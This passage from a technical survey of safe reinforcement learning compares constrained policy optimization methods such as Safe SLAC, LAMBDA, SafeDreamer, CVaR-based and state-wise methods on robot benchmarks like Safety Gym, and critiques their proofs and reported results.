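| Table | Nearly solve for the best policy before each multiplier update | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 100 times |
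| Table | One policy update per multiplier update | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 100,000 times |
| Table | The same, from an accurately solved first policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 3,200 times |
| Log-linear | The same, from an accurately solved first policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 3,200 times |

A log-linear policy scores actions with a weighted sum of fixed features. The last result requires features that keep the approximation error at or below the order of $\epsilon^4$. Unlike most earlier results, these results do not assume that the robot can start in every possible state. Some earlier theorems cover broader policy classes, but they require technical conditions that even log-linear policies do not satisfy. None of the results in the table covers networks that learn their own features, such as those used in the robot experiments.

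Yu and colleagues also prove last-iterate convergence in the tabular setting, but their method may converge to a point that exceeds the constraint limit. Their proof requires a small $\beta$ to keep the feedback between policy and multiplier stable, but a smaller $\beta$ loosens their bound on the final violation.

### Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Learned multipliers are also used at large scale outside robotics, in fine-tuning language models. Developers often fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward learned from people's comparisons of responses. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues had people compare responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model $R$, and the harmlessness comparisons trained a cost model $C$. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one.

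The fine-tuning problem is a CMDP in which a whole response counts as one action:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le d$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$ and $y$ is the model's response. Dai and colleagues used a learned multiplier to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Human evaluators judged the result more helpful and less harmful.

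The constraint averages cost over prompts as well as responses, and harmless responses have a negative cost. If 95 of 100 responses have a cost of −1 and the other five have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero. A limit of zero therefore allows harmful answers to some prompts if the answers to other prompts are harmless enough to offset them.

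## Safe SLAC: constraints when the agent sees only images

CPO, PCPO and RCPO assume that the policy receives the state as a fairly short list of numbers. A robot with only a camera gets a larger but less complete input. Most of the pixel values in Hogewind and colleagues' images are irrelevant to safety, and the robot has to learn which ones matter during trials in which it can do harm. Each image also omits parts of the scene and shows no motion. Safe SLAC learns a compact summary of past images and then trains a policy on that summary, using a Lagrange multiplier much as RCPO does.

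### The constrained problem with a hidden state

In a partially observable MDP, the robot never sees the state $s_t$. It receives an observation $x_t$, drawn with probability $X(x_t|s_t)$. Adding a cost limit gives a constrained partially observable MDP (CPOMDP), in which the policy can use everything the robot has seen and done so far:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,x_1,\ldots,x_t,\,a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1})$$

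This history grows with every step. In theory, a belief $b_t$, which gives the probability of each possible state, can replace it without losing anything relevant. After each action and observation, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto X(x_{t+1}|s')\sum_s P(s'|s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.3 to there being a hazard behind it. It turns round, and its camera, which detects a hazard 90% of the time when one is there, shows nothing. The probability falls to $0.03/(0.03 + 0.7)$, or about 0.04. The expected number of contacts from driving that way is now also about 0.04, so the limit averages over what the robot cannot see as well as over chance events.

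Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, claim to prove that agents without access to the true state underestimate future risk. Their proof does not show this, because it treats cost like reward, as something the policy maximises. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. A robot trying to hit the hazard would make 1 contact if it could see it and 0.5 on average if it could not, which is the inequality they prove. But 0.5 is the correct expected cost for a robot that picks a door without knowing where the hazard is, so the robot is not underestimating its risk. Better sensors would lower that cost by helping it avoid the hazard.

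### A latent model that also predicts cost

Computing exact beliefs is impractical for a robot with continuous states and camera images. Safe SLAC approximates them with a latent state $z_t$, a list of 232 numbers that a neural network infers from past images and actions. It takes this model from the stochastic latent actor-critic (SLAC), which Lee and colleagues published in 2020, and adds a prediction of cost. Training minimises

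$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t -\log p(x_{t+1}|z_{t+1}) - \log p(r_{t+1}|z_{t+1}) - \log p(c_{t+1}|z_{t+1}) + D_{KL}\left(q(z_{t+1}|x_{t+1},z_t,a_t)\,\|\,p(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

The first three terms penalise latent states from which the model cannot reproduce the image, the reward or the cost. The last term compares $q$, the latent state the model infers after receiving the new image, with $p$, the one it predicted beforehand. This term is small when the model predicts well what happens next.

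The cost term matters because touching a hazard may change only a few pixels, which may have little effect on the image term. Hogewind and colleagues also got better results by assuming a large pixel variance of 0.4. Doubling this variance halves the weight of pixel errors relative to cost errors, but they say the large variance helps because successive images differ so much in these tasks.

Training uses sequences of only 10 decisions, each of which the robot carries out for two time steps, so the loss does little to train the model to remember a hazard that left the camera's view much earlier. Even so, on one navigation task, a policy that acted on the latent state earned more reward than one that acted on a short window of recent images, and both were safe.

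### Two critics and a multiplier from real episodes

Two further networks evaluate actions in the latent state. The reward critic $Q^r$ predicts future reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the safety critic $Q^c$ predicts future discounted cost. The policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\log\pi(a|z) - Q^r(z,a) + \lambda Q^c(z,a)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the randomness bonus and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier.

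An earlier method for fully observed tasks set the multiplier from the safety critic's average prediction over stored states. Hogewind and colleagues found that, with this method, the critic's bias was large enough to prevent safe learning. An error that is the same for every action does not change which action the policy prefers, but it shifts the multiplier. If a policy's true cost is 40 and the critic underestimates it by 20, the estimate of 20 is below a limit of 25, so the multiplier falls. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the bias to the hidden state, the reuse of old data and the critic's reliance on its own predictions after a single step. Standard corrections for biased critics did not solve the problem.

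Safe SLAC therefore applies RCPO's update rule to the undiscounted cost of actual training episodes. The paper's text describes this rule, but the loss it prints, $\lambda\sum_t c_t - d$, would have a different effect. Minimising that loss would lower $\lambda$ after any episode with contacts, even one far over the limit.

The paper also gives conflicting learning rates for the multiplier, $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in the text and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ in the table of settings. At the lower rate, an episode that exceeds the limit by 25 adds 0.00005 to the multiplier, which starts at 0.02, so doubling it takes 400 such updates.

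### A weaker kind of softness

Hogewind and colleagues prove no bound on Safe SLAC's constraint violations, so the evidence for its safety, both during and after training, is only experimental. By contrast, CPO has a proven bound on how far each exact update can exceed the cost limit, and RCPO is proven to converge to a feasible policy under strong assumptions.

Training also begins with 60,000 time steps of random actions, which supply the latent model's first data. The multiplier has no influence during these 60 full episodes, which make up 6% of a million-step run. Nothing in the algorithm limits the safety cost of this phase, although a random policy is not necessarily very dangerous, since a robot that jitters near its starting point may touch little. The published curves show only separate evaluation episodes, so they leave out the cost incurred in this phase.

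### Six tasks from a robot's camera

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on six navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and three training runs per task. Four tasks use a simple point robot, one uses a car (CarGoal1) and one uses a four-legged robot (DoggoGoal1). They compared Safe SLAC mainly with LAMBDA, which also learns from images and comes from *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022).

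Safe SLAC met the limit on every task except DoggoGoal1 and earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2, which has more hazards, it was slightly behind LAMBDA after a million steps, needed about 40% more data to catch up, and then kept improving until training stopped at two million steps. LAMBDA trained for only a million steps on that task, but its reward had already levelled off.

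On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC earned far more reward than any other method but slightly exceeded the cost limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate, from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$, greatly reduced the violation but also lowered the reward. Hogewind and colleagues made this change after seeing the result, and with a physical robot, the run that exceeded the limit would already have happened. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to this learning rate and suggest better multiplier control, such as the PID rule, as future work.

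Neither algorithm solved PointPush1, in which the robot has to push a box to a goal and the box blocks the camera's view during the push. Safe SLAC stayed within the limit but made little progress. Earlier experiments by As and colleagues gave strong evidence that the blocked view was the cause. LAMBDA failed even when they removed the safety constraint, but it solved the task safely when they made the box partly transparent. The older algorithms that did better on this task used simulated distance sensors that can detect things through objects.

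Safe SLAC also ran faster than LAMBDA. On the same hardware, a million steps on PointGoal1 took 10 hours and 14 minutes with Safe SLAC and 13 hours and 20 minutes with LAMBDA. Huang, Wang and colleagues later tested both on five tasks. The times they list average 22 hours for Safe SLAC and 33 for LAMBDA, although their paper gives Safe SLAC's average as 17.7.

Three training runs are few for judging differences in reward. On similar tasks with sensor inputs, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) found that the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the average score in each direction with three runs, and about 22% with five. Safe SLAC's clearest result is therefore its very high reward on DoggoGoal1, where it exceeded the safety limit. Its smaller leads over LAMBDA are less certain.

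### LAMBDA: the highest cost among five models

LAMBDA learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions, and trains its policy mostly on simulated experience. A policy can exploit errors in such a model, for example by driving through a hazard that the model has failed to learn. As and colleagues guard against this by sampling five versions of the model that all fit the data reasonably well. From the same starting state, LAMBDA simulates 15 steps in each version and takes the highest estimate of reward and, separately, the highest estimate of cost:

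$$\max_{\pi}\max_{\theta} \; J(\pi,\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta'} \; J_C(\pi,\theta') \le d$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are versions of the model. Suppose the five cost estimates for a policy are 10, 14, 18, 22 and 30. Their average of 18.8 is within a limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses the highest estimate, 30, and so raises the penalty. Optimism about reward makes the robot more likely to try promising behaviour whose results are uncertain under the model.

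The highest of five samples is not a true upper bound. If the real cost behaved like one more draw from the same distribution, it would exceed all five estimates one time in six. As and colleagues also have to assume that the true dynamics are among those the model can represent.

Hogewind and colleagues argue that this pessimism wastes part of the cost budget. The table gives LAMBDA's raw scores. The last column converts LAMBDA's average training cost per step into a cost per 1,000-step episode.

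| Task | Final reward | Final cost (limit 25) | Average cost per episode in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

The criticism fits three of the six tasks, where LAMBDA used less than half its budget, but on the other three it used at least 85%. Combining pessimism with optimism also seems to have helped, since replacing the highest estimates with an average of the five models generally made the policies less safe and lowered their rewards.

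Pessimism did not always keep LAMBDA within the limit during learning. Its final policies all met the limit, but on five tasks the average training episode exceeded it (last column). As and colleagues call safety during learning an open question. In later work, they adapted ACTSAFE, their algorithm for safe exploration, to camera images.

### SafeDreamer: checking plans before acting

Safe SLAC uses its latent model to summarise images and never to simulate the future. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, put more of the work on the model. In one version of their algorithm, the robot plans before every action:

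1. It samples about 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicts the reward and cost of each.
2. It scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode and keeps the sequences that fall below the limit.
3. It selects the most rewarding of these. If too few are safe, it selects the sequences with the lowest cost.
4. It samples new sequences around the selected ones, repeats this six times in all, and executes only the first action of the resulting plan.

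With a cost limit of 2 per 1,000-step episode, a 15-step plan passes only if its predicted cost is below about 0.03, so a plan with a 5% chance of one contact would fail. Planning misses hazards more than 15 steps away, so a second version adds a safety critic and a PID-controlled multiplier. A third version avoids the delay of planning by training an ordinary policy on simulated experience, as LAMBDA does.

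On five image-based tasks, the third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost, and its final cost was close to zero. Huang and colleagues did not set the limit to zero because the model predicts a small positive cost even in safe states, so no plan would have met that limit. Safety depends on how well the model represents the scene. When they stopped training the model to reconstruct images, the cost no longer fell.

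Driving the cost close to zero can reduce the reward. On a racing task with camera input, SafeDreamer had an average cost of 0.43 and a reward of 25.3, compared with 56.4 and 32.2 for the same kind of world model without a constraint.

These results do not show whether SafeDreamer or Safe SLAC performs better under the original conditions, because Huang and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 2, gave the robots a rear camera as well as a front one, and made each action last four time steps instead of two. They also list a multiplier learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for Safe SLAC, which matches the table in the Safe SLAC paper but is a hundred times the value in that paper's text. If they ran it at that rate, the multiplier may have been much less stable than Hogewind and colleagues intended.

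### A barrier in the latent space

All these algorithms limit a total over the episode. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, instead try to keep the robot out of unsafe states at each step. They borrow the barrier function from control theory, a function $B$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A network learns $B$ on the latent state, with the help of another network that predicts which latent states are unsafe. Training also encourages the policy to satisfy

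$$B(\bar{z}_{t+1}) - B(z_t) + \alpha B(\bar{z}_{t+1}) > 0$$

where $\bar{z}_{t+1}$ is the expected next latent state. With $\alpha = 1$, the next value has to be more than half the present one. A robot at 0.6 has to stay above 0.3, so it may approach a hazard but not enter it. A robot already in a hazard at −0.6 has to rise above −0.3, which moves it towards safety.

If these conditions held exactly everywhere and the next state were certain, a robot that started safe would stay safe. The algorithm instead adds them as penalty terms to the policy's training loss, and the condition on the next state applies only to the expected next state in a learned model. Zhan and colleagues state that hidden information rules out a formal guarantee. They consider violations unavoidable for a robot that starts in an unknown place with one forward-facing camera.

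Their method finished with lower costs than LAMBDA and Safe SLAC on all of the same six tasks. It also incurred less cost during training on all but PointGoal2, and its rewards were similar. Like the others, it failed to push the box in PointPush1. The lower training cost is the more important result because it addresses the weakness shown in LAMBDA's last column.

### Image-based results since 2025

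In PIGDreamer, Huang, Wang and colleagues use information that is available in a simulator but not in the real world. During training, the critics and a second world model receive the true positions of hazards and goals. The policy learns to act on images alone, and a further loss pushes its latent state towards one that contains the hidden information. Only the image-based parts remain after training.

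The paper reports near-zero costs at a limit of 2, but its tables are inconsistent. One lists costs of at most 2.01 on five tasks, while another lists 12.5 for PointButton1 and 6.8 for RacecarGoal1. On a second benchmark, PIGDreamer averaged a reward of 10.7, compared with 4.5 for SafeDreamer, and took 28% longer to train. Its average cost was no lower, and nearly two thirds of the reward gain came from one task. In the same study, Safe SLAC failed on PointPush1 and RacecarGoal1 and had considerable violations, though it was again tested at a limit of 2 and with the higher multiplier learning rate.

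Other work adds models trained on much broader data. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains simulated cars with a world model and a Lagrange multiplier. It adds safety guidance from a vision-language model, which interprets images in words. This guidance lowered the average cost on all six driving tasks, from 3.8 to 1.8 in the best case but by only 6% in the weakest. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies safe reinforcement learning to robot policies that take images and verbal instructions, and uses a video model as the simulator.

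The 2026 tests by Tomilin and colleagues suggest that the latent model contributes a lot. They trained four algorithms without world models on 64-by-64 images for 500 million steps, hundreds of times as many as Safe SLAC used. On five of eight tasks, none learned a useful policy, not even the one that ignored cost. On the other three, all earned less reward than with sensor readings, and the constrained algorithms had more trouble staying within the cost limit. A camera on the robot worked better than an external one.

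Most of the evidence for world models comes from navigation tasks. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) describes earlier image-based 3D benchmarks as limited to simple navigation and introduces more complex tasks built on the video game Doom. It does not test Safe SLAC, LAMBDA or SafeDreamer, so its results do not show that world models would succeed on these tasks.

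## Limiting rare bad episodes and single states

CPO, PCPO, RCPO and Safe SLAC limit a policy's average cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still have an occasional disastrous episode, as the 95/5 policy does. Several later methods use the same trust regions, critics and multipliers to enforce stricter constraints, such as limits on the average cost of the worst episodes or the highest cost at any time step.

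### Conditional value at risk from ten episodes

Suppose a robot's last ten episodes had costs of 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 45 and 90. Their average is 20, within a limit of 25. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at $\alpha = 0.2$ is the average of the worst two, 67.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is the cost of the worst one, 90. The policy fails a CVaR limit of 25 at either level.

An estimate based only on the worst episodes is noisy, because a batch of 100 episodes contains just ten from the worst tenth. Two methods, WCSAC and TRC, therefore estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost from all the data and assume that costs follow a bell curve. CVaR then has a closed form:

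$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point with a fraction $\alpha$ of the curve below it. The factor multiplying $\sigma$ is 1.40 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 1.75 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Without the bell-curve assumption, the highest possible CVaR for a given mean and standard deviation is $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, which raises the factors to 2 and 3. The ten episodes have a standard deviation of 26.5.

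| | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual CVaR | 67.5 | 90 |
| Bell-curve formula | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| Highest possible for this mean and deviation | 72.9 | 99.4 |

The normal distribution underestimates the tail here because most episodes cause little harm and a few cause a great deal, which is common when harm comes from rare accidents.

### WCSAC and TRC: assuming a bell curve

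WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), from 2021, has a safety critic that predicts the variance of future cost as well as its mean. A critic can learn this because squared costs also have a recursive form. If the present cost is $c$ and the later discounted cost is $G$, then

$$(c + \gamma G)^2 = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,G + \gamma^2 G^2$$

and the critic's predictions for the next state supply the averages of $G$ and $G^2$. The Lagrange multiplier then weights each action's CVaR instead of its expected cost. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an action with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 counts as 23.5, while one with the same mean and a deviation of 10 counts as 37.5. Like other learned multipliers, WCSAC's provides no bound on violations during training.

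*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) uses the same formula in CPO's update. Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, with an error term that grows with the largest policy change in any state. Keeping that term would force very small steps, so they drop it and use a trust region instead. The algorithm they ran therefore has no proven limit on violations. The full bound also holds only if costs are normally distributed.

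They trained simulated robots to reach goals among hazards, with $\alpha = 0.125$ and a CVaR limit of 0.025 violations per time step. The table gives a score (total reward divided by one plus the number of violations), followed by the CVaR.

| Method | Point robot | Car | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9, CVaR 0.017 | 15.6, CVaR 0.016 | 11.1, CVaR 0.019 |
| WCSAC | −0.2, CVaR 0.167 | 5.6, CVaR 0.067 | 10.5, CVaR 0.009 |
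| CPO | 8.3, CVaR 0.058 | 12.9, CVaR 0.041 | 6.0, CVaR 0.056 |

TRC was the only one of the three methods to meet the limit on every robot. Kim and Oh attribute WCSAC's low scores to early violations that drove up the multiplier and made the policy too cautious. That doesn't explain the result on the point robot, where WCSAC's final CVaR was almost seven times the limit.

The CVaR figures come from the bell-curve formula. For the four-legged robot under TRC, the reported mean and deviation are compatible with a true CVaR of about 0.028, slightly over the limit. The training curves show only average violations, so they don't show whether CVaR stayed within its limit during learning.

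The last test ran policies trained in simulation on a real wheeled robot, a Jackal. In ten episodes each, TRC had no collisions and a reward of 12.5, CPO had four collisions and a reward of 3.2, and WCSAC had no collisions but a reward of −0.6. After ten episodes without a collision, the collision probability per episode could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Much of the 1.93-fold improvement reported in the abstract comes from this test. TRC scored 3.91 times as high as the next best method on the Jackal, but only 1.27 times as high on average in the three simulated tasks. None of the comparisons includes an unconstrained agent, so the reward lost to the CVaR limit is unknown.

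### Cantelli CPO: no assumption about the shape

Tangri and Calliess limit the probability that an episode exceeds its budget, and they do so without assuming a bell curve. Setting Cantelli's bound to at most $\alpha$ and rearranging gives the condition

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \le d$$

The left side is the highest possible CVaR from the table of ten episodes, so a policy that meets this condition also meets a CVaR limit of $d$. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the mean has to be seven standard deviations below the limit. For a normal distribution, about two standard deviations would keep 98% of episodes within budget.

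CPO needs a quantity that is a sum over steps, and the squared cost of an episode can be written that way if the robot keeps track of the cost so far, $y_t$. Without discounting, a step with cost $c_t$ adds $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$. For costs of 1, 0 and 2, the steps add 1, 0 and 8, which sum to $3^2$. Cantelli CPO's estimate uses every episode with a nonzero cost, so its noise does not grow as $\alpha$ shrinks, whereas a direct CVaR estimate at $\alpha = 0.02$ relies on about 2 episodes in 100. Cantelli CPO loses this advantage when the share of episodes with any cost is no larger than $\alpha$.

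The table shows results with $\alpha = 0.02$, averaged over the second half of training in 30 runs. CPO received a cost of 1 for each episode over budget, CVaR-CPO limited the CVaR directly, and PPO had no constraint.

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Runs within the 2% limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a battery budget | Cantelli CPO | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
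| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | PPO | 69% | 0% | 1,321 |
| Point robot, goals and hazards | Cantelli CPO | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | PPO | 51% | 0% | 69.0 |
| Grid with icy tiles | Cantelli CPO | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | PPO | 31% | 0% | 1.0 |

Cantelli CPO was the safest method but lost about 94% of the unconstrained reward on the first two tasks and a third on the last. Some loss is unavoidable, since PPO exceeded the budget in most episodes of those two tasks. On the point robot, CVaR-CPO was equally reliable and got more reward, although with standard errors of 2.0 and 0.6 the difference could be due to chance.

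On the ant and point-robot tasks, every run violated the Cantelli condition by the end. The mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the budget for the ant and 5.0 for the point robot, instead of the required 7. The policies mostly met the 2% limit anyway, because the inequality allows for worse distributions than the real ones. At the same margins, a normal distribution would underestimate the rate of over-budget episodes by a factor of 2 million for the ant and 30,000 for the point robot. This is strong evidence against the assumption in WCSAC and TRC that costs are normally distributed, at least far out in the tail.

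The method's bound on violations during training includes CPO's factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, which is infinite here because Tangri and Calliess did not discount costs. Their reliability figures also exclude the first half of training.

### Penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the cost with the amount by which an episode exceeds its budget:

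$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; C(\tau) - d)\right] \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. In the list of ten episodes, only the last two exceed 25, by 20 and 65, so the expected excess is 8.5. The cheap episodes earn no credit to offset them. The constraint also limits CVaR, which is never more than $d$ plus the expected excess divided by $\alpha$. With a budget of 25, an expected excess of 0.5 keeps $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ at or below 30.

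The best action depends on the cost so far, since a robot that has already made 24 contacts has to be more careful than one that has made none. The policy therefore takes the remaining budget as an input, which also lets a user change the budget after training. The algorithm learns a Lagrange multiplier from complete episodes, so early policies can break the constraint.

In a task where a simulated car drives to goals, a version that limited only the average cost stayed just under its budget on average but often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than twice the budget. Penalising the excess reduced the expected excess almost to zero, with a relatively small loss of return.

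### The highest cost at any step

Limiting the cost at every time step would require a separate constraint for each step. State-wise constrained policy optimization (SCPO) instead limits the highest cost in an episode. It turns this maximum into a sum by adding up each increase in the highest cost so far. For costs of 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 0.5. If the state includes the highest cost so far, a critic can learn these increases and a CPO-style update can limit them.

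SCPO limits the expected maximum cost in an episode, which is still an average over episodes. If the cost is 1 for contact and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability that an episode contains any contact. A limit of 0.1 therefore allows contact in up to one in ten episodes.

In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO), Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) add the variance of the maximum. If $D$ is the highest cost in an episode and $w$ is the limit, the constraint and the resulting guarantee are

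$$\mathbb{E}[D] + k\,\text{Var}[D] \le w, \qquad \mathbb{P}(D \le w) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{1 + k^2\psi}$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. With $k = 10$, the guaranteed probability is 96% if $\psi = 0.25$ and 50% if $\psi = 0.01$. If some policy has the same highest cost in every episode, such as standing still in a safe place, $\psi$ is zero and so is the guaranteed probability. Cantelli CPO avoids this problem by using the standard deviation in place of the variance.

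The guarantee holds without knowledge of how the robot's actions change its state, but it requires exact worst-case quantities over all states. The program replaces two of these quantities with tuned constants and some maxima with averages over states.

The proof also contains an error. The record charges must be summed without discounting, but Zhao and colleagues derive their variance bound for $\gamma < 1$ and then let $\gamma$ approach 1. The bound contains the term $(\gamma - \gamma^h)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $h$ is a number of steps. For $h = 2$ this equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The paper replaces it with a term proportional to $h(1-h)$, which is −2 for $h = 2$. This negative term makes the bound too small, so the proof does not establish the probability stated in the theorem.

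The experiments covered 19 tasks and seven simulated robots, from a point mass to a humanoid, with a cost limit of zero. Zhao and colleagues report that, in the eight tasks they show in detail, ASCPO brought episode costs close to zero faster than 11 other algorithms while its reward also rose quickly. The costs fell during training, so early policies were not safe. PCPO had a lower violation rate than ASCPO on the drone task, but its reward rose slowly and unsteadily.

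With a limit of zero and no negative costs, SCPO's and ASCPO's constraints allow the same policies, because an expected maximum of zero rules out any cost. ASCPO's lead therefore comes from how it trains, not from a stricter definition of safety. Its overall score also barely reflects lost reward, because it averages three ratios to unconstrained TRPO. Cutting the episode cost to a hundredth of TRPO's adds about 33 points, while losing all the reward subtracts only a third of a point.

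### A probability limit for humanoids and drones

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses a cumulative cost to keep the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state at or below a limit $\delta$. In an episode of $n$ steps, each unsafe step has a cost of $1 - \delta/n$ and each safe step has a cost of $-\delta/n$. If the expected total is at or below zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of an unsafe episode.

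The converted limit is stricter than the original when unsafe steps come in runs. With $\delta = 0.05$, a drone that spends 20 steps too close to an obstacle whenever it makes a mistake may make one in only 1 of every 400 episodes, although the original limit would allow mistakes in 20 of them.

Discounting weakens the conversion. Mestres and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ because it worked better, and they prove how much this loosens the limit. For the humanoid, with 500-step episodes and $\delta = 0.1$, their formula multiplies $\delta$ by about 30. The resulting bound on the probability is about 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

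Each update starts from an ordinary PPO step $p$ and finds the closest step $\xi$ that satisfies

$$\alpha V + \nabla V^\top \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0$$

where $V$ is the expected cost minus its limit, $\alpha$ sets how much of the slack the step may use, and the $\beta$ term reserves room for curvature. If the policy starts within the limit, its violation stays below a fixed bound throughout training with high probability. Unlike CPO's bound, this one includes sampling error and bias in the estimates.

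But the theorem requires far more data than the experiments used. The squatting policy has about 164,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. Even if every entry of the gradient estimate is at most 1, each update needs more than 600 million episodes to keep the error within 0.1 with a failure probability of 0.001. The experiments used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 24 steps each. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that they did not meet the sample and step-size conditions and have no tight bounds on the bias.

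The experiments used a Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to walk, squat and crawl within limits such as a minimum or maximum height, and a small Crazyflie drone, which had to fly between targets while avoiding obstacles. In simulation, the method's policies broke the constraints much less often than PPO's and achieved a similar reward. On the squatting task, the method was safer than CPO and achieved a higher reward. It was also safer than a learned multiplier, with nearly the same reward. A fixed penalty did about as well once its weight was right, but the right weight depended heavily on the task.

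The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The humanoid carried out its movements, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues report no failure rate for these tests, so we can't tell whether the real robots kept to the 5% and 10% limits.

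## How the algorithms compare on shared benchmarks

Each algorithm's designers chose the tasks, limits and settings for their own tests. In those tests, Achiam and colleagues found CPO safer than a learned multiplier, and Yang and colleagues found PCPO safer than CPO. Shared benchmarks give every algorithm the same tasks and cost limit. Their results contradict both rankings, though they also conflict with each other.

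### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with three robots. Point moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each robot can learn to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals.

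The robots have to avoid up to five kinds of object:

- hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through
- vases, which are fragile and move when touched
- pillars, which are fixed and solid
- gremlins, which move about
- buttons other than the one the robot should press.

Each combination of robot and task has a version with no dangers, one with some (level 1) and one with many (level 2). Levels 1 and 2 together provide 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. The robot uses simulated lidar to detect each kind of object separately.

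A time step with any unsafe contact has a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit on total undiscounted cost at 25 per episode, so a robot may be in unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps on average. They recommended a subset of six tasks for researchers with little computing power, and Hogewind and colleagues later tested Safe SLAC on those six.

### Cost rate: counting the harm done while learning

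Ray and colleagues recommend three measures. Two describe the policy at the end of training: its average return and its average cost per episode. The third, the cost rate, covers the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total time steps during training}}$$

With 1,000-step episodes, a limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. Suppose a robot trains for 10 million steps, with an average cost of 100 per episode in the first half and 20 in the second. Its final policy meets the limit, but its cost rate over all of training is 0.06. It has made 600,000 unsafe contacts, compared with 250,000 for a robot that stayed exactly at the limit. If the training happens on a real robot, those contacts cause the harm, and neither of the final measures includes them.

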